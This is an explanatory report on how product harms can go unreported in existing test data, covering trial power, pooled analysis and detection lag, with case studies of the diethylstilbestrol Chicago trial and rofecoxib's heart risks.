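# Why harms from a product can go undetected for years after the test data existed

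## Background: testing a product for harm and analysing the data again

Manufacturers test drugs, pesticides and many other products for harm before selling them, and regulators review the results. The test records usually still exist long after the review. In several well-documented cases, someone reanalysed them years later, using methods that were already available at the time of the first review, and found a harm that the review had not reported. Most of these cases are from medicine, and one is from pesticide regulation. Artificial intelligence developers, and outsiders working with their data, have since made similar discoveries.

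In this report, evaluation data are the records people make when they test a product, such as trial results, animal studies, test scores and logs of AI test runs. The original reviewers are those who first judged these data, whether the maker, the investigators, the regulator or a journal. A reanalysis is a new analysis of existing evaluation data, by the same people or by others.

Somebody may hide a harm, but a harm can also go unreported when nobody hides it, because of how trials are designed and how much small numbers vary by chance.

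### How a controlled trial works

In a controlled trial, investigators give one group of participants the product and give a control group either a placebo (an inert lookalike) or another product. In a randomised trial, they assign participants to the groups at random, so that the groups should differ, on average, only in what they receive. In a blinded trial, neither the participants nor the staff know who is taking what.

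The investigators measure the outcome they set up the trial to study, such as pain after twelve weeks, and also record adverse events. An adverse event is any harm that happens to a participant, whether or not the product caused it, so a leg broken on the way to the clinic counts. These records are useful because investigators can compare them with the control group's. For example, some people in their sixties have heart attacks without taking any drug, and the control group shows roughly how many to expect.

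Analysts often compare the groups using the relative risk, which is the rate of an event among those given the product divided by the rate in the control group. If 5 of 1,000 people on a drug have a heart attack and 2 of 1,000 in the control group do, the relative risk is 2.5. A relative risk of 1 means the rate is the same in both groups.

With only seven heart attacks, another trial of the same drug might easily produce 3 against 4. Analysts therefore report a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that the data are compatible with at a stated level, usually 95%. If investigators repeated the same study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). By convention, a result is "statistically significant" when the 95% interval for the relative risk excludes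 1. For 5 heart attacks against 2, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 13, so the result is consistent with the drug halving the risk or multiplying it by 13.

### Why trials are sized for the benefit

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. It rises with the number of participants, the size of the effect and, for most harms, how common the event is without the product.

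Suppose that a painkiller brings relief to 50% of patients and a placebo to 40%. By the standard formula, a trial needs just under 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If the painkiller also raises the rate of heart attacks from 2 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, a trial needs about 6,100 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the increase. The smaller trial would be expected to record about two heart attacks on the drug and one or none on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

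Participants cost money, so sponsors have little reason to recruit more of them, or run a longer trial, than they need to show a benefit. The philosopher Stegenga (2016), in *Hollow Hunt for Harms*, argues that trial designers increase a trial's power to detect benefits at the expense of its power to detect harms. Adding participants increases both, so the trade-off lies in which participants the designers choose. They prefer to exclude people who are old, frail or taking other medicines, because a benefit is easier to detect in a uniform group, but these are often the people a drug is most likely to harm.

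Stegenga cites calculations by Tsang, Colley and Lynd that show how low a trial's power to detect harms can be. They took trials that had reported no statistically significant serious harms and calculated the chance that each would have found one, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.37. At 0.07, a trial misses a real harm of the assumed size 93 times in 100. Hammad and colleagues, who work for drug companies, agree that most trials of efficacy lack the power to settle questions of safety, but they regard calculating power after a trial has ended as misleading. Their objection is strongest when the analyst bases the calculation on the effect the trial found, and much weaker when the analyst uses a harm large enough to matter, chosen without regard to the result.

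Regulators have written these limits into their standards. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline that European, American and Japanese authorities share, covers drugs for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening. Under the guideline, regulators expect about 1,500 people to have taken such a drug before approval, including 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. They do not expect the tests to characterise events that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

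A harm may well be correctly recorded in a trial's tables, as a 5 in one column and a 2 in the next, among perhaps two hundred other events such as headache, rash and falls. A reviewer who tests all of them should expect about five to look significantly worse on the drug even if the drug is harmless, at least where the events are common enough for the test to work properly. This is a fair reason not to raise an alarm over every imbalance, but it doesn't justify treating the absence of significance as evidence of safety. Singh and Loke (2012), in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, reject that inference for any trial with too little power. Often nobody does the tests at all. According to *Understanding current practice, identifying barriers and exploring priorities for adverse event analysis*, a survey of trial statisticians, published trial reports mostly present harms as simple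 counts with little formal analysis.

### When no one has the event

Even a count of zero leaves room for a serious harm. If the true rate of an event is *p*, the chance that none of *n* people has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate compatible with a count of zero at the 95% confidence level. For fairly large *n*, this rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

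This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths. They said it is valid for *n* above 30. With no events among 1,000 people, the true rate may still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, 3,000 of them could suffer the event. If none of ICH's hundred patients followed for a year has a serious reaction, the only conclusion, according to the guideline, is that the yearly rate is no greater than 3%.

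For very rare conditions the rule can be nearly useless. Hammad and colleagues give the example of 6,000 patients followed for six months, or 3,000 person-years, without a case of liver failure. The upper limit on the rate is 1 per 1,000 person-years. Since liver failure might normally occur at a rate of 1 per 100,000 person-years, this result rules out only an increase of more than a hundredfold. The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event if it had occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 guide, therefore advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the investigators looked whenever a study reports zero events, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

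### Adding the trials together

Most products go through more than one trial. A pooled analysis, or meta-analysis, combines several trials to estimate one effect. Suppose five trials of the same drug, with 1,000 people per group, each find the 5 heart attacks against 2 described above. Five reviewers who each read one trial will see a relative risk of 2.5, an interval from about 0.5 to 13, and no significant difference. A reviewer who pools the trials one at a time will see the interval narrow until the difference becomes significant.

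| Trials combined | Heart attacks, drug | Heart attacks, control | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.8 to 8.0 |
| 3 | 15 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.97 to 6.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 | 1.1 to 5.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.2 to 5.2 |

The estimate stays the same as trials are added, but the uncertainty shrinks, and from the fourth trial on the interval excludes 1. Repeating the calculation each time a trial is added is called a cumulative pooled analysis, and it shows when an effect became visible. The painkiller rofecoxib is the best-known case in which such an analysis was possible well before anyone acted on it.

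In practice, with rates this low, some of the five trials would show no excess, purely by chance. They would also differ in dose, length and type of patient. Adding up the columns is safe in the example because the groups are all the same size, but in general it can mislead badly. Suppose one trial enrols very sick patients and puts two on the drug for every one on placebo, while another enrols healthy people in equal groups. The combined drug group then has a larger share of sick people than the combined placebo group, so a harmless drug looks harmful. Analysts avoid this by comparing the groups within each trial first and then averaging the comparisons.

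A pooled analysis also depends on which data the analyst can obtain. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies that compared published articles with unpublished documents on the same trials. An analyst who relied on the articles alone would have missed a median of 64% of the adverse events. Adding unpublished data narrowed the confidence interval in 15 of 20 pooled analyses, but in most of them it did not markedly change the direction or significance of the result.

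The fullest source is participant-level data, which contains a record for each person in a trial. An analyst who has only published totals must accept the categories that the original reviewers chose, whereas one with individual records can check when an event happened, whether the person was still taking the drug, and what the doctor wrote down. Categories matter because investigators may use several words for the same harm. *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1* (Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li, 2021) gives the example of drowsiness, lethargy, sedation and somnolence, which a standard medical dictionary groups under a single term. The harm is harder to notice when a table lists these four separately. Some companies and regulators now release individual records through public repositories, though preparing them for analysis takes a great deal of work.

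### Which cases fit the pattern

Not every late discovery of a harm belongs here. A case fits if it meets four conditions:

- The data existed. The records that later revealed the harm were already there when the original reviewers made their judgement, or at some identifiable date well before the harm was recognised.
- The method existed. The reanalysis used techniques that the original reviewers could have applied.
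- The original reviewers did not report the harm. They may have printed the numbers, but they did not identify them as a harm.
- The harm is real. Later and better evidence confirms it. Where such evidence fails to do so, the reanalysis was a false alarm.

Concealing a known harm differs from failing to detect one, because the reviewers saw what was in the data. Qureshi and colleagues quote an anonymous trialist, interviewed for a study published in 2010, whose team had found more harm among the treated patients: "we ditched it because we weren't expecting it". Better statistics would not have prevented that omission. The distinction is not always clear, though. To save space, many authors report only the adverse events that exceed some frequency, such as 5% of participants. This rule leaves rare harms out of the article even when no one intends to deceive, but authors can also use it to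 hide harms deliberately.

The pattern does not cover harms that appear only after longer exposure, because the existing data could not have revealed them. Stegenga mentions methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit disorder that can stunt children's growth by up to 2 cm. Researchers found this effect only three years after the start of treatment, so a trial lasting a few weeks could not have shown it. The pattern also excludes harms that only a new method can reveal. If a laboratory develops a test next year that finds early kidney damage in blood samples stored since the 1990s, the results will be new evidence.

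### Detection lag and its starting date

The detection lag is the time between the date when the data were sufficient to show a harm and the date when the harm was recognised. It is hard to measure mainly because people can disagree about when data are sufficient. If the five trials in the table ended one per year and regulators recognised the harm in year ten, the lag is six years, counting from the first interval that excludes 1. But testing again after every trial raises the chance of a false result, so an analyst who does this might require a 99% interval. That interval still barely includes 1 after all five trials, so by this standard the lag has not begun. Someone else might consider three trials sufficient if the side effect is deadly and the drug has safe substitutes.

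No scientific or legal rule settles the choice. Singh and Loke point out that regulators have well-established standards for showing that a drug works but no accepted gold standard for showing that it harms. Their own example shows how much the choice can change the result. In a large trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone, published in 2005, 14 of 2,605 patients on the drug had bladder tumours, against 6 of 2,633 on placebo. The trial's investigators judged that the 11 tumours found within a year of the start could not plausibly be due to treatment. Excluding them left 6 against 3, too few to tell whether the drug raised the risk. Singh and Loke kept the early tumours and removed one from the placebo group because it was benign. The relative risk became 2.83, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 7.85, and they said that conclusive proof of harm had been available in 2005.

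"Conclusive" is too strong. With the benign tumour included again, the interval runs from about 0.9 to 6.1, so whether the result is significant depends on how one patient is classified. Singh and Loke had other grounds for suspicion, including bladder cancers in animals before the drug's approval. Whether the delay should be counted from 2005 depends on how much weight one gives to those other grounds.

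The date at which the data were sufficient to detect the harm also depends on who had access to them. A manufacturer with every individual record may have had enough data years before an outsider who could read only the published articles. Anyone who sets the date afterwards also risks hindsight bias, because they already know which line of the results table turned out to matter and the original reviewers did not.

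## Diethylstilbestrol: a 1953 trial reread in 1978

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that obstetricians prescribed to prevent miscarriage. In 1953 doctors in Chicago published a randomised trial of the drug, which gave outsiders early access to the data. The doctors concluded that DES did no good, but in 1978 two researchers reanalysed the published figures and concluded that it had caused miscarriages. By then American regulators had already warned doctors against giving it to pregnant women because of a different harm, which the trial could not have revealed.

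### Why obstetricians prescribed it

The chemist Charles Dodds and his colleagues first made DES in 1938. It was cheap and unpatented, and could be taken as a tablet. Many doctors in the 1940s believed that a fall in oestrogen caused miscarriage. Ibarreta and Swan point out in *The DES story* that the fall is a consequence of miscarriage, not a cause. Researchers in Boston also measured the hormones of pregnant women and thought that DES corrected a shortage of progesterone, another hormone that sustains pregnancy. According to Herbst (2015), in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment*, their faulty assays did not measure progesterone.

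The main evidence that DES worked came from Olive and George Smith at Harvard. In 1948 they reported that 78% of the women they had treated for bleeding between the sixth and twenty-first weeks carried the pregnancy to twenty-eight weeks. The highest rate they found in the literature for untreated women was 50%. This comparison is weak because the Smiths' patients may have differed from the women in the other reports. For example, a woman who starts treatment in the twentieth week has already passed the period when most miscarriages happen.

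The next year the Smiths compared treated and untreated women in their first pregnancies. *DES clinical experiment (prevention of late pregnancy complications), 1949* reports that, among babies born at full term, more of those whose mothers took DES weighed over eight pounds. The untreated women received no placebo. The Smiths also left out every patient who miscarried before the fetus could have survived outside the womb, so their analysis could not have shown whether DES was causing miscarriages.

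Doctors also relied on their own cases. Testing Treatments' *Diethylstilboestrol* describes a British obstetrician who prescribed the drug to a woman who had had two stillbirths. She then had a living baby. But some women with such a history have a healthy baby without treatment, so one success is very little evidence that the drug worked.

In 1947, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved DES for preventing miscarriage. Four years later it concluded that the drug was safe in pregnancy and stopped requiring manufacturers to file an application before selling it for this purpose, according to the Institute of Medicine's *DES Case Study* (1994). Some manufacturers' advertisements, quoted in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018), recommended DES for "routine prophylaxis in ALL pregnancies", not only for women at risk of miscarriage.

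### The Chicago trial

Dieckmann, Davis and colleagues (1953), in *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value*, tested this broad use of the drug in a double-blind trial at the University of Chicago's maternity hospital. They gave DES to 840 women, in increasing doses on a schedule the Smiths had suggested, and an identical placebo to 806. The women took the tablets for at least 5 weeks, and for 15 weeks on average. According to the Institute of Medicine, the doctors did not tell the women that they were in a study or what drug they were taking.

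DES did not reduce miscarriages, premature births, overdue births, toxaemia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure now known as pre-eclampsia) or deaths around the time of birth. Premature babies in the DES group were neither longer nor more mature for their age than those in the placebo group. According to Ibarreta and Swan, the trial found no statistically significant differences in adverse pregnancy outcomes.

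The investigators analysed the women in three groups, by their previous pregnancies and births, and then repeated the analysis after adjusting the groups to match the Smiths' patients. This was a sensible way to answer the Smiths, but the smaller groups made a difference in either direction harder to detect. If the adjustment included the Smiths' rule of leaving out early losses, the second analysis also could not have detected an increase in miscarriages.

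When the team presented the results to other obstetricians, George Smith conceded a weakness in his own work: "We also wish we had given a placebo to our controls." Willard Allen of St. Louis reported virtually identical results from 350 of his own patients. Davis, closing the discussion, said that all the Chicago data were on IBM punch cards and that anyone could examine them.

### The 1978 reanalysis

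In *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol*, a 1978 letter to the *Lancet*, Brackbill and Berendes reanalysed the figures Dieckmann's team had published, so they did not need the cards. They wrote that the figures clearly showed a significant increase in miscarriages, premature births and neonatal deaths among the women given DES. Ibarreta and Swan note that the methods used in the reanalysis had been available in 1953. If Brackbill and Berendes were right, these harms went undetected for 25 years after the trial was published.

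A trial of this size could plausibly have shown such an effect, because miscarriage is far more common than the heart attacks in the painkiller example above. If 5% of the women on placebo miscarried and DES raised the rate by half, to 7.5%, a two-sided test comparing groups of 840 and 806 women would have about a 55% chance of giving a significant result.

How clear the increase was may also depend on the test. A two-sided test checks for a difference in either direction, while a one-sided test for harm checks only for an increase. With invented counts of 60 miscarriages among the 840 women on DES and 40 among the 806 on placebo, the relative risk is (60/840) ÷ (40/806), or 1.44, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 2.12. In a two-sided test, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large is about 6.5%, so the result is not significant at the conventional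 5% threshold. In a one-sided test, the probability is about 3%, so the result is significant.

A one-sided test can be defended because a safety reviewer cares only about harm, but choosing its direction after seeing which group did worse doubles the chance of a false alarm. Brackbill and Berendes wrote after doctors had learned that DES was dangerous, so a one-sided test would need a better justification than the direction of the Chicago figures. A significant two-sided result would avoid this objection. Either way, an excess like the one in the example would have deserved attention in 1953, because an interval from 0.98 to 2.12 includes a doubling of the risk and rules out all but a tiny benefit.

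The Institute of Medicine reported a much larger effect, writing that twice as many women on DES had miscarriages and small babies. The miscarriage claim is hard to reconcile with the trial, which found no significant difference. If 5% of the placebo group and 10% of the DES group had miscarried, the relative risk would have been 2, with an interval from about 1.4 to 2.9, and an ordinary two-sided test would have detected the difference. The Institute's claim, taken from a 1981 legal chronology, is best left aside.

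Combining the trials gives better evidence. Bamigboye and Morris (2003) reviewed the randomised and quasi-randomised trials in *Oestrogen supplementation, mainly diethylstilbestrol, for preventing miscarriages and other adverse pregnancy outcomes*. In quasi-randomised trials, investigators assign patients by a predictable rule such as alternation. According to Cochrane, the organisation that published the review, DES increased miscarriages, premature births and the number of babies weighing under 2,500 grams. The review found no reduction in stillbirths and neonatal deaths, but its summary does not report an increase.

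| Outcome | Dieckmann and colleagues, 1953 | Brackbill and Berendes, 1978 | Bamigboye and Morris, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscarriage | Not reduced | Increased | Increased |
| Premature birth | Not reduced | Increased | Increased |
| Death around birth | Not reduced | Neonatal deaths increased | Not reduced |

The review therefore supports two of the letter's three claims, but it is only partly independent confirmation, because the Chicago trial was itself one of the larger randomised trials of DES. The Institute of Medicine reports that in a separate trial at Tulane University in New Orleans, more of the women on DES also had miscarriages and premature births, and the control group had bigger, healthier babies. Allen's smaller study found no difference in premature labour. On balance, the evidence for a real increase in miscarriages and premature births is good, but the evidence for an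 increase in neonatal deaths is weaker.

### How "no benefit" came to mean "no harm"

Dieckmann's team had asked whether DES reduced the complications of pregnancy. The answer would be "no" whether the drug had no effect or made the complications more common. With the invented counts of 60 and 40, the statements "DES did not reduce miscarriages" and "the difference was not significant" would both be true. A doctor reading them could easily conclude that the tablets did nothing, although the best estimate would be a 44% increase in miscarriages.

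Davis described the trial's purpose in similar terms, saying the problem was to find out whether the drug was worth the time, effort and money of giving it to large numbers of women. All of these would be wasted if the drug did not work, but he did not mention that it might harm the baby. The historian Warsh (2023) writes that the team did not consider DES particularly harmful to the women or their fetuses.

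This assumption had some support at the time. Oestrogen rises steeply in a healthy pregnancy, and according to *The Diethylstilbestrol Legacy*, doctors took this as a reason to think a supplement was harmless. Herbst adds that the first examinations of newborns whose mothers had taken DES showed nothing abnormal. But researchers had been reporting since 1938 that DES caused cancer in laboratory animals. Karnaky, an early advocate of the drug, noticed darkened skin around the nipples of exposed newborns, a sign that the hormone was acting on the child. In 1948 Bernard Laplan, a physician who believed in DES, cautioned that it might have latent effects on the infant's reproductive system. Ibarreta and Swan, who collected these warnings, say that doctors largely ignored them.

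A doctor who thought DES useless but harmless had little reason to refuse it to a frightened patient. Robinson and Shettles, two doctors who had found DES ineffective in 1952, wrote that magazine articles had praised it so often that "it now requires a courageous physician to refuse this medication". The Smiths continued to defend DES, and at the 1953 meeting George Smith said he was convinced that it had reduced late complications and saved many babies.

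The Smiths' supporters could also object that the Chicago trial had tested the wrong women. Herbst notes that the Chicago patients were healthy, while the Boston patients had a history of bleeding or repeated pregnancy losses. Olive Smith said in 1953 that she and her husband had never recommended the drug for every pregnancy. DES might still have helped some high-risk women, but this objection doesn't justify the routine use that manufacturers were advertising, which was close to what the Chicago team had tested. UChicago Medicine reports that about ten years after the trial, the National Academy of Sciences still rated DES "possibly effective" against miscarriage.

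Historians and doctors disagree about how much prescribing fell. Warsh writes that DES began to lose favour once the trial appeared, whereas Herbst believes that doctors still used it heavily in the 1960s. Heinonen's *Diethylstilbestrol in Pregnancy* (1972) used market research to estimate that 10,000 to 16,000 girls born each year between 1960 and 1970 had been exposed before birth, with an upper limit of 50,000. Assuming as many boys, the likelier range implies about 220,000 to 350,000 exposed children over the eleven years. Brackbill and Berendes cite an estimate of up to 2 million women treated in all. On these figures, prescribing had probably fallen well below its peak but still exposed a large number of children.

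Brackbill and Berendes argued that doctors might have avoided the exposures after 1953 if someone had analyzed the Chicago data correctly. This is plausible, since a finding of harm is a much stronger reason to stop than a finding of no benefit. Yet the Tulane results already showed more miscarriages among the women on DES, and doctors kept prescribing it. A correct analysis would probably have reduced the exposures, but it might not have ended them.

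### The cancer in the daughters

In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston began to see clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer rare even in older women, in patients in their teens and early twenties. One patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES while pregnant and wondered whether it mattered. Herbst and his colleagues then ran a case-control study, which compares the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. They reported in 1971 that the mothers of seven of the eight patients had taken DES.

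Ibarreta and Swan report that none of the 32 controls' mothers had taken DES, while UChicago Medicine says one had. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. If DES had no connection with the cancer, the probability that so many of the eight patients' mothers had taken it would be about 1 in 2 million with no exposed control mothers and about 1 in 300,000 with one. These figures ignore the matching of patients to controls. Seven months after the study appeared, the FDA told doctors not to use DES in pregnancy.

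No reanalysis of the 1953 figures could have found this cancer, because the Chicago children were infants then and the average age at diagnosis was 19. Even following all of them into adulthood might have missed it. Herbst puts the risk at about 1 in 1,000 among exposed daughters, and the 840 women on DES would have had roughly 420 daughters, so the expected number of cancers is 0.4 and the chance of seeing none is about two in three. The case-control method worked because the investigators started with patients who already had the cancer. They were also lucky, as Ibarreta and Swan observe, that the cases reached a single hospital in a city where the Smiths' work had made DES popular. If the same patients had gone to several hospitals, the doctors at each might have seen only one case and considered it a curiosity.

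Most of the other injuries to the children also took years to appear. Doctors found that many exposed daughters had a misshapen uterus or cervix, and that as adults they had more trouble conceiving and more premature births. These problems were much more common than the cancer, so following the Chicago children for many years could have revealed them, but the records of their mothers' pregnancies could not have.

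The mothers' own cancer risk was harder to settle. *Diethylstilbestrol and the risk of cancer* (1979), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued that most published studies of treated women lacked the power to detect a 50% increase in risk. It estimated a more than twofold risk of cancer overall. Herbst's later summary mentions only an apparent increase in breast cancer among the mothers.

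Nobody had told the Chicago mothers what they were taking, so they could not have given Herbst the clue he got in Boston. Three of them later sued the university and the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, alleging that they received no warning until late 1975 or 1976, at least four years after the link with cancer became public. The university settled and agreed to provide free medical examinations for all the children exposed in the trial.

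## Rofecoxib: heart attacks in trials that were not added up in time

Merck sold the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, from 1999 to 2004. It withdrew the drug after a trial in which people taking it had nearly twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and other clots as people taking a placebo. An estimated 80 million people had taken it by then.

The evidence on rofecoxib was spread over dozens of trials, some of which Merck had not published, whereas the evidence on diethylstilbestrol came mostly from one published trial. Two groups of outside researchers later pooled the rofecoxib trials in date order and concluded that the danger had been detectable by 2000 or 2001. But Merck had also pooled its trials, as early as September 2000, and had found a higher risk only in comparison with one other painkiller, naproxen. Much of the dispute is therefore about which comparisons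 should be pooled.

### From approval to withdrawal

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 reduces the substances that protect the stomach lining, which can lead to ulcers and bleeding. Merck developed rofecoxib to block only COX-2. The FDA approved it in May 1999 based on trials that lasted three to six months in patients at low risk of heart disease (Karha and Topol, 2004, *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*).

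The label still carried a warning about the stomach, and Merck wanted the FDA to remove it. The company's briefing for the agency's advisers, *VIOXX™ Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research Study (VIGOR)* (2001), describes the VIGOR trial as a way to prove that rofecoxib was safer for the stomach and to secure a new label. Between January 1999 and March 2000, investigators randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Li, the FDA's statistician, reports in *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee* that 56 patients on rofecoxib had an ulcer, perforation or bleed in the stomach or upper gut, compared with 121 on naproxen. The relative risk was 0.46 (0.33 to 0.64), which was the kind of result Merck had hoped for.

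Heart attacks, however, were more common on rofecoxib, affecting 20 people (about 0.5%) compared with 4 (0.1%) on naproxen. The relative risk is about 5, with an interval from about 1.7 to 14.6. If the two drugs carried the same risk, 24 heart attacks would split this unevenly about once in 650 trials, so chance is a poor explanation even if a reviewer had checked thirty other outcomes. There were 22 deaths on rofecoxib and 15 on naproxen, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On rofecoxib, 21 fewer patients had complicated stomach events (16 against 37) and 16 more had heart attacks, so the gains and losses in the most serious categories were similar in size.

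Merck sent these results to the FDA in June 2000. Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, notes that they did not appear in a journal until that November and that the FDA's advisers did not meet to discuss them until 8 February 2001. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that a consultant from the Cleveland Clinic asked at the meeting for a longer comparison with placebo. Berman (2021) accuses the advisers of avoiding their responsibility to acknowledge the risk. The FDA and Merck changed the label on 11 April 2002, 22 months after the agency received the data. They added advice that doctors use caution in patients with ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart.

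The evidence that led Merck to withdraw rofecoxib came from a trial testing whether the drug prevented new bowel polyps. In APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), investigators assigned 2,586 people who had had polyps removed to take either 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo daily for three years. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had a confirmed thrombotic event (a blood clot, such as one causing a heart attack or stroke). The relative risk was 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11). The trial's safety board and steering committee recommended stopping it about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

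Even then, experts disagreed about whether the risk outweighed the benefit. In February 2005, a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that the benefits of Vioxx still justified selling it, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Arthritis sufferers may see relief with re-approval of Cox-2 pain relievers* (2005).

### The naproxen explanation

VIGOR had no placebo group, so its result could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, that naproxen prevented them, or both. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues point out in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) that the published VIGOR article described a lower risk on naproxen but never discussed a higher one on rofecoxib.

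The pharmacology was consistent with either naproxen preventing heart attacks or rofecoxib causing them. Naproxen, like aspirin, reduces the body's production of thromboxane, which makes platelets clump into clots, so Merck had a plausible reason to think naproxen protected the heart. But the body uses COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and stops platelets from clumping, and researchers had known since the mid-1990s that rofecoxib lowered prostacyclin. A drug that reduces prostacyclin but not thromboxane might be expected to promote clots.

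The size of naproxen's protective effect is more informative than its mechanism. If rofecoxib were harmless, naproxen would have to prevent four out of five heart attacks to explain the relative risk of 5 in VIGOR. Jüni's team combined 11 observational studies of people who took naproxen and got a relative risk of 0.86 (0.75 to 0.99), a reduction of about 14%. Allowing for that much protection lowers the VIGOR result only from 5 to about 4.3. Even with the most favorable end of each interval for Merck, 1.7 for VIGOR and 0.75 for naproxen, the result is still about 1.3.

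Observational studies can mislead, because doctors choose painkillers partly according to a patient's health. The Merck-funded studies also found more protection than the others. Later studies gave Merck's explanation even less support. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham and colleagues, 2005) found a risk about 14% higher on naproxen among members of the Californian health plan Kaiser Permanente, and Managed Healthcare Executive reports a later pooled analysis in which naproxen's relative risk was close to 1. However, only one of Jüni's 11 studies had come out before the advisers met in February 2001. They had little published evidence for rejecting Merck's explanation, although the prescription databases that researchers later used already covered the 1990s.

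A direct test would have been a randomised trial that compared heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib, naproxen or placebo. Doctors could hardly leave people with painful arthritis on a placebo for a year, so the investigators would have needed participants with another condition. The control groups in the trials Jüni pooled typically had 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year. At that rate, a one-year trial would need about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in heart attacks.

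A trial needs far fewer participants if they resemble the people who took the drug. More than 40% of rofecoxib users in Tennessee's Medicaid programme had a history of cardiovascular disease, and heart attacks in that population were eight times as common as in the trials. About 2,000 people per group would then be enough. Such a trial exposes people with cardiovascular disease to a suspected danger, but doctors were already prescribing them the drug without tracking the outcomes. Topol and his colleagues called in 2001 for a trial designed to assess cardiovascular risk. According to Karha and Topol, Merck did not run one in patients with coronary disease. Merck's own account, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), dates the company's protocol for a study of cardiovascular outcomes to 2002.

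Merck already had data from trials that compared rofecoxib with something other than naproxen. In September 2000 it examined interim data from two placebo-controlled trials in people with early Alzheimer's disease or mild memory problems, and it pooled its wider set of trials. It reported no discernible difference between rofecoxib and placebo, or between rofecoxib and painkillers other than naproxen. These results were the best argument in the company's favour, and the outside analyses have to be judged against them.

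### Two cumulative pooled analyses

Jüni's team collected 18 randomised trials in patients with arthritis or back pain, from journals and the FDA's files. Using methods that already existed in 2000, they entered each trial under the year its heart data first reached the FDA, a major conference or a journal, and recalculated the relative risk of a heart attack at each step.

Before VIGOR, the pooled trials included 5,193 patients and 16 heart attacks, with no sign of harm. VIGOR added 24 heart attacks. By the end of 2000, the pooled trials included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the relative risk of a heart attack with rofecoxib was 2.30. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

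Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and five colleagues published the other analysis in 2009. Through lawsuits against Merck, they obtained participant-level data from 30 placebo-controlled trials, six of them unpublished, with 20,152 participants in total. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports the team's claim that 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe had never been included in a safety analysis. Ross's team counted deaths from any cause together with cardiovascular clots. They compared rofecoxib only with placebo, so naproxen could not affect their result.

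The table gives the main estimates. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

| Analysis | Data up to | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jüni, heart attacks, all comparison groups | End of 2000 | 2.30 | 1.22 to 4.33 | 0.010 |
| Jüni, heart attacks, all comparison groups | End of 2001 | 2.24 | 1.24 to 4.02 | 0.007 |
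| Ross, deaths and clots, placebo only | December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 | 0.07 |
| Ross, deaths and clots, placebo only | June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 | 0.05 |
| Ross, deaths and clots, placebo only | April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 | 0.02 |
| Ross, deaths and clots, placebo only | September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 | Below 0.001 |

Jüni's result depends heavily on VIGOR, and so on whether naproxen protects the heart. Without VIGOR, the final relative risk is about 1.6, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 3.2. When Jüni's team split the trials by comparison group, they found relative risks of 2.93 against naproxen, 1.55 against other painkillers and 1.04 against placebo, the order one would expect if naproxen protected the heart. They set this pattern aside because the differences between the groups were well within chance (p = 0.41). But with only 64 heart attacks, their test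 could easily have missed a real difference. The stronger argument against Merck's explanation is the separate evidence that naproxen protects the heart too little to account for VIGOR's result.

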